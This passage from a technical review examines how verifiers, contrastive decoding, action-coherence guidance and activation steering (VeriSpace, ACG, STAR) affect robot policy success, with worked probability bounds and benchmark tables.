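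The training data come from recorded demonstrations. At each recorded moment, the researchers sampled actions from a policy and measured how far each was from the demonstrator's action. In every pair, the closer action $a^W$ counts as better than the other, $a^L$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(F(a^W)-F(a^L)\big),$$

where $F$ is the verifier's score and $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better action's score rises above the other's. A second loss teaches the written reasoning, using examples that general-purpose vision models generated.

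These labels measure similarity to the demonstrator, not success. Suppose the demonstrator steers left (−1) around a kitchen island, and the two candidates are straight ahead (0) and right (+1). Straight ahead gets the better label because it is closer to −1, even though it leads towards the island and the right-hand route is safe. A single command rarely commits the robot to a collision, so such labels may do little harm. But if the demonstrations always show an object in the same place, the verifier can learn the same shortcut as the policy.

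### What the verifier added on a real robot

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested VeriSpace with $\pi_0$-FAST on a real arm, with 50 rollouts per task. The last two tasks had no demonstrations. One used a new object, and the other had its target location inside a drawer.

| Task | $\pi_0$-FAST | With VeriSpace | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato on plate | 60% | 72% | 12 |
| Cube on plate | 64% | 82% | 18 |
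| Stack cubes | 54% | 74% | 20 |
| Pepper on plate | 60% | 64% | 4 |
| Cube in drawer (unseen) | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| Banana on plate (unseen) | 52% | 66% | 14 |

The gain on the banana task alone could be chance, but the combined gain on the two unseen tasks, from 53 to 71 successes in 100 rollouts, is unlikely to be chance. The paper also suggests that VeriSpace is particularly effective in unfamiliar conditions, because the average gain was larger on the unseen tasks (18 points) than on the familiar ones (13.5 points). With so few rollouts, the 4.5-point difference is weak evidence for that claim.

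Depth information seems to matter a lot. Removing it lowered average success on the real arm from 72.3% to 63.6%, compared with 58.3% for the policy alone. In SimplerEnv, VeriSpace raised OpenVLA's success from 37% to 55%, but $\pi_0$-FAST's only from 57% to 60.5%. Both policies did slightly worse with an earlier verifier, V-GPS, than with no verifier. Using more than eight candidates hardly helped, and OpenVLA reached only 56% with 32.

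The check also takes time. OpenVLA alone takes 0.21 seconds per action, and repeating the sampling raised this to 1.59 seconds. Zhao, Guo and colleagues cut the sampling to 0.47 seconds by reusing shared computations. Scoring adds 0.15 seconds, for a total of 0.62 seconds on one graphics processor, or 0.28 seconds when the work is spread over eight. An object moving at 10 centimetres a second travels about 2 centimetres during OpenVLA's usual delay and 6 during the single-processor check. It isn't clear whether these timings include writing out the reasoning, which would normally take a model of this size much longer.

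### How many tries a verifier can afford

Soh and Lim analyse a planner that can refuse to act. It proposes a complete plan, asks a verifier about it, and executes the first plan the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none after $q$ tries, the planner abstains. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance of accepting a bad plan, $c$ the lowest chance of accepting a valid one, and $\rho$ the share of proposals that are valid. The chance $H$ of executing a bad plan and the chance $A$ of abstaining then satisfy

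$$H\le q\,\varepsilon,\qquad A\le(1-c\rho)^q.$$

Allowing more tries makes abstention less likely but increases the chance that the verifier accepts a bad plan. If the verifier accepts 1% of bad plans and the designers want at most 5% of outputs to be bad, the first bound allows five tries. If 30% of proposals are valid and the verifier accepts 90% of those, the bound on abstention is $(1-0.27)^5$, or 21%. If an unfamiliar scene cuts the share of valid proposals to 5%, the bound rises to $(1-0.045)^5$, or 79%.

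The same rates show how far one can trust an accepted plan. On each try, the verifier accepts a valid plan with probability $c\rho$ and a bad one with probability $\varepsilon(1-\rho)$, so the share of accepted plans that are bad is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\rho)}{c\rho+\varepsilon(1-\rho)}.$$

| Valid proposals | Bound on abstention after five tries | Accepted plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 2.5% |
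| 5% | 79% | 17% |

The five-try limit is stricter than necessary in the familiar scene. Only 2.5% of accepted plans there are bad, so the planner would stay below the 5% cap no matter how many times it tried. In the unfamiliar scene, it would exceed the cap on the seventh try. The verifier has the same error rates in both scenes, but the plans it accepts in the unfamiliar scene are more likely to be bad because the planner proposes many more bad plans there for every good one.

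VeriSpace always acts, so it has no such limit on tries, but it also depends on the proposals. If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being valid, all eight are invalid in 66% of decisions, and even a perfect verifier would have no valid action to choose. Replay makes this worse because the candidates aren't independent. A policy that has memorised one reach may produce eight slightly different versions of it, all aimed at the spot where the bottle used to be.

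### Why feedback helps more than repetition

Repeated sampling discards a rejected plan and then draws from the same distribution again. This becomes impractical in long tasks, where valid plans are rare because every step has to succeed. Feedback-guided search uses the result of each check to change the next proposals. If a path hits the kitchen island within its first half metre, the planner can discard every path that starts the same way without generating the remainder of each one.

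Soh and Lim calculate the benefit. Suppose a check identifies a family $B$ of plans that are all bad, and let $Q(B)$ be the share of proposals that belong to it. Removing the family raises the share of valid proposals from $\rho$ to

$$\rho^+=\frac{\rho}{1-Q(B)}.$$

If 5% of plans are valid and each check removes half of the remaining bad plans without discarding any valid ones, the share of valid plans rises to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46% after four checks.

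Their theorem shows that the number of rounds needed rises exponentially with the length of the task if the valid share stays constant or grows only as a fixed power of the number of rounds, but only in proportion to the task's length if the share multiplies by a constant factor each round. For example, each step of a task might have a 90% chance of going well, with a verifier that accepts 90% of valid plans and a 10% limit on abstention. The bound for repeated sampling then requires about 500 tries for 50 steps and 96,000 for 100. If the valid share doubles each round until it reaches 100%, 10 rounds are enough for 50 steps and 17 for 100.

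The verifier in the earlier example accepts too many bad plans for even 17 rounds. To keep the bound on bad outputs at 5%, it would have to accept fewer than 0.3% of bad plans. Soh and Lim therefore also recommend checking and replanning after each skill, which replaces one long search with several short ones. They didn't test this kind of search on a robot, and the theorem doesn't show that any practical check can double the valid share each round.

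### Steering away from jerky motion

A steering method changes how the policy computes an action. *ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Action Coherence Guidance, which works with flow-matching heads. A policy that imitates the pauses and jitter in human demonstrations can knock an object away just before grasping it.

In many of these heads, each action in a chunk has its own token, and an operation called self-attention lets the tokens exchange information. ACG runs a second version of the head in which, in some layers, each token can attend only to itself. The actions in the chunk then no longer fit together well, and the resulting motion is jerky. ACG compares the two versions and pushes the chunk away from the jerky one:

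$$v_{\text{ACG}}=v+\lambda\,(v-v_{\text{jerky}}).$$

Here $v$ is the usual velocity in the refinement process, and $\lambda$, normally 3, sets the strength. If one component of the velocity is 1.0 in the usual version and 0.9 in the jerky one, ACG uses 1.3. Setting $\lambda$ too high takes the chunk outside the range of actions the policy learned, and performance falls.

Park and colleagues tested ACG mainly on NVIDIA's GR00T-N1. The real-robot scores below include partial credit, such as for placing one of three strawberries.

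| Test | GR00T-N1 | With ACG |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (simulated) | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| DexMimicGen (simulated, two-handed) | 40.6% | 44.0% |
| Three strawberries (real arm) | 43.6% | 74.4% |
| Tic-tac-toe pieces (real arm) | 38.3% | 56.7% |

Computation rises by a factor of about 1.5. ACG also helped $\pi_0$ on the two real tasks, by 12 and 13 points.

Park and colleagues also tried averaging five sampled action chunks. This smoothed the motion too, but the arm often hesitated between strawberries because the average combined separate paths. So the actions this VLA policy samples sometimes fall into more than one mode, unlike those of most of the small policies Pan and colleagues examined.

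ACG does not check whether the arm is heading towards the target. It may prevent a fumbled grasp, but it would change little about a smooth reach towards an empty spot, because that motion is already coherent.

### Comparing actions with and without the target

Contrastive decoding uses a similar subtraction to address actions that ignore the image. It comes from language models, where, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains in a survey of decoding methods, it compares the scores $z^+$ that a model normally gives to possible next tokens with the scores $z^-$ from a deliberately worse version:

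$$P=\text{softmax}\big(z^++\alpha(z^+-z^-)\big).$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) applies this idea to robots by running the policy on the camera image and on a copy with the target object masked. If an action is about as likely without the target as with it, the target probably isn't the reason for the action. In terms of probabilities, each action's new weight is

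$$\frac{p_{\text{original}}^{\,1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}^{\,\alpha}}.$$

Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of reaching for the bottle's old position and a 40% chance of reaching for the bottle itself. With the bottle masked, the chances become 90% and 10%. At $\alpha=1$, the weights are $0.6^2/0.9=0.4$ and $0.4^2/0.1=1.6$. After normalization, the chance of reaching for the bottle rises from 40% to 80%.

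The method works only if the policy responds to the target to some degree. If the policy has a 99% chance of reaching for the old position with or without the bottle in view, the contrast is zero. The contrast is also zero when the bottle has been removed, as in LIBERO-PRO's missing-object trial, because there is nothing to mask. Steering can therefore correct partial replay but not complete replay. The method also needs a way to locate the object, such as an object detector, which may fail in unfamiliar scenes too. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* tests the method on OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and the diffusion policy Octo.

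Qiu and colleagues argue that ordinary contrastive decoding suits language better than robotics, where several motions may be correct. Strong contrast can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. If two good routes have probabilities of 55% and 45%, and masking the image makes them equally likely, setting $\alpha=4$ changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. Their method spreads probability across the feasible routes and uses entropy to adjust the contrast strength automatically. It raised OpenVLA's success rate.

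*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) contrasts the policy with a version that receives no instruction, to keep the policy from acting on the scene alone. On LIBERO-CF benchmark tasks with little training data, this raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s instruction-following accuracy by 9.7% but its success rate by only 3.6%, so the arm evidently chose the right task more often than it completed it. Using a separately trained model for the version without instructions increased these gains to 15.5% and 8.5%.

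Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that contrastive decoding didn't really reduce invented objects in models that answer questions about images. Much of its improvement on a standard test came from misleading factors, including a crude shift of the model's answers in one direction. Such a shift is less likely to raise a robot's success rate, but a control would still be useful. If the explanation is right, masking an irrelevant object instead of the target should remove most of the benefit.

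### STAR: adjusting the network's internal state

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, also began by masking the target, but measured how much this changed the network's internal activations. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the effect grew through the early and middle layers and shrank in the last ones, just before the action. They conclude that information about the target fades on its way to the output. Part of the drop may come from the measure itself, which divides the change by the size of the activations, because activations in networks of this kind usually grow from layer to layer.

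Each layer $k$ normally adds an update $\Delta h^k$ to the activations. In the last third of the layers, STAR replaces this with a running average $m^k$, which carries over part of the earlier layers' updates:

$$m^k=\beta\,m^{k-1}+(1-\beta)\,\Delta h^k,\qquad h^k=h^{k-1}+m^k.$$

With $\beta=0.4$, the new update gets 60% of the weight and the running average from earlier layers gets 40%.

$\beta$ varies between 0.25 and 0.55 with the robot's sensed motion. It rises when the gripper moves quickly in a steady direction and falls when speed or orientation changes suddenly, as is common near a grasp, so that STAR interferes less during delicate movements. Most of STAR's gain in SimplerEnv depended on this adjustment. OpenVLA scored 30.3% alone and 36.0% with STAR, but no more than 31.6% with a fixed $\beta$. Other ranges for $\beta$ scored between 28.9% and 34.1%. This comparison used the same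 tasks as the main test, so the 36.0% is probably somewhat optimistic.

STAR needs no second pass through the network and adds 3.3% to the computing time. On a real robot that had to put a pear in a bowl, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 17 of 40 rollouts without STAR and 19 of 40 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The tests on LIBERO-PRO's longer tasks are more informative because they separate the kinds of change. The figures are success rates in percent.

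| What changes | GR00T-N1.5 | With STAR | $\pi_{0.5}$ | With STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | 81.2 | 82.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Object appearance | 40.4 | 48.0 | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| Object position | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Task | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| Environment | 73.8 | 76.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 |

The only large gain for $\pi_{0.5}$ is on changed tasks. That gain is hard to interpret because LIBERO-PRO's usual scripts can give the policy the old instruction, and the paper doesn't say which instruction the policy received. With moved objects, STAR made almost no difference to either policy.

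### Do the checks work where the policy doesn't?

A verifier or steering signal is most useful in scenes where the policy is unreliable, but those scenes may be just as far out of distribution for the verifier. VeriSpace's two unseen tasks provide the best evidence that a check can still help. Its depth input may explain this, since the geometry of a gripper and an object stays the same when the object is new. But $\pi_0$-FAST already succeeded in more than half of those rollouts, so good candidates must have been fairly common. The tests didn't include a scene where the policy almost always fails, or a displaced camera, which would make VeriSpace's calculated positions wrong just as it would RageVLA's.

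LIBERO-PRO's position test puts $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T-N1.5 in such a scene, and STAR's results there are discouraging. STAR strengthens information that the network has already extracted, so it can do little if the network hasn't located the moved object correctly or if its last layers can't turn the new location into a motion. Park and colleagues didn't test ACG under deliberate changes of scene.

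Success rates also can't show whether the verifier got worse. Suppose an unfamiliar scene cuts the share of valid proposals to 5% and raises the false-acceptance rate from 1% to 5%. By the earlier formula, 51% of the accepted plans would be bad, compared with 17% if only the proposals got worse.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues report task success but not how often their verifier prefers a bad action to a good one. Researchers could measure this directly in a simulator by moving the target progressively farther, sampling many actions from the same saved state, and running each one to see whether the robot can still complete the task. Comparing the outcomes with the verifier's scores would show how far the target can move before the verifier chooses no better than chance, and whether the policy fails at a shorter distance.
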